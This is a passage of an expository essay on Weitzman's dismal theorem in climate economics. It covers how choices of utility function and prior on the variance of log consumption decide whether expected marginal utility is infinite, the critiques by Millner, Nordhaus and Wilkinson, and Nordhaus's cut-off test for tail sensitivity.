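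But ν also affects ordinary decisions. At current consumption, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduces relative risk aversion from about 4 to 0.8. With ν = 1, an extra dollar is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's consumption. The result becomes stable because the utility function assigns destitution a fairly small loss, so Weitzman's reply is still persuasive.

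Society's average utility can be unbounded even if each person's utility is bounded. Suppose a person's utility is −(0.1 + C)^(−φ), where C is consumption relative to today's level and φ varies between people according to an exponential distribution with mean 1. Everyone's utility is finite even at zero consumption, but average utility is minus infinity once consumption falls below about 27% of today's level, because a tiny minority is extremely averse to risk. Millner acknowledges that this requires φ to have no upper limit.

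He also criticises using average utility when a catastrophe would reduce the population. He prefers to sum the amount by which each person's utility exceeds a fixed level. Very low consumption then counts for less because few people would be alive to experience it, and the total usually stays finite.

A utility function that flattens for both very good and very bad outcomes would also give Wilkinson's heavy-tailed future a finite expectation. He prefers to keep using moral value itself and extend the rule for comparing options so that it can rank some options that have no expected value.

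### What the prior has to exclude

Weitzman notes that M can be finite only if the prior for s falls faster than any power of s. This condition is not sufficient when log consumption is normally distributed. With η = 2, expected marginal utility for a given s is then proportional to e^(2s²), so the prior has to fall about as fast as e^(−2s²). Millner suggests that an exponential prior, the maximum-entropy choice for a positive parameter, would make the predictive tail thin. But in the normal case M would still be infinite, because e^(−s) falls much more slowly than e^(2s²) grows.

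A firm upper limit on s makes M finite, but the value of M depends heavily on where that limit is. At s = 3, one standard deviation is a twentyfold change in consumption, and at s = 5 it is a 150-fold change. If the mean of log consumption is zero, a one-in-a-million posterior probability that s is 3 adds about 66 to expected marginal utility. The same probability that s is 5 adds about 5 × 10¹⁵.

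The critics disagree about where a better prior could come from. Nordhaus says that most knowledge of climate sensitivity comes from physics rather than repeated sampling, so a neutral prior ignores much of what scientists know. Millner worries that expert opinion already reflects the climate observations, so an analyst who used it as a prior would count those observations twice. But he also sees no good reason to treat climate sensitivity as the spread of log consumption, as Weitzman's prior assumes.

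### The world or the prior

The dismal theorem holds for every finite record, so M would be infinite after a million quiet centuries just as it would after ten violent ones. The infinity therefore comes from the assumptions rather than the data, specifically from combining a utility function that is unbounded near zero with a prior whose influence no finite record can remove.

Weitzman's comparisons between risks support this reading. He worries more about climate change than about asteroids or genetically modified crops because people know less about its extremes, and he represents this limited knowledge by a low value of n + k. The theorem gives an infinite M for any value of n + k, so his ranking must rest on judgements about finite probabilities and losses. Those judgements could be right, and limited experience is a good reason not to set the probability of disaster to zero.

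A prior that limits the shape parameter to values between 0 and 0.5 allows floods of any height but still gives a finite predictive mean, provided the posterior mean of the scale is finite. Some analysts may accept the infinite mean because ruling out heavy tails seems overconfident, but Wilkinson distinguishes giving every possible outcome a positive probability from the much stronger requirement of giving every possible probability distribution a positive probability.

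Nordhaus suggests a test of whether the tail determines a decision. An engineer calculates how far buildings should be from a fault using only earthquakes with a yearly probability of at least 1%, then repeats the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance levels off, rarer earthquakes no longer affect the building code. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the calculation has no best answer until someone justifies a limit on the losses, the utility function or the prior. For climate policy, Weitzman recommends that economists show results for many assumptions about extremes and tell policymakers when the answer depends on them.
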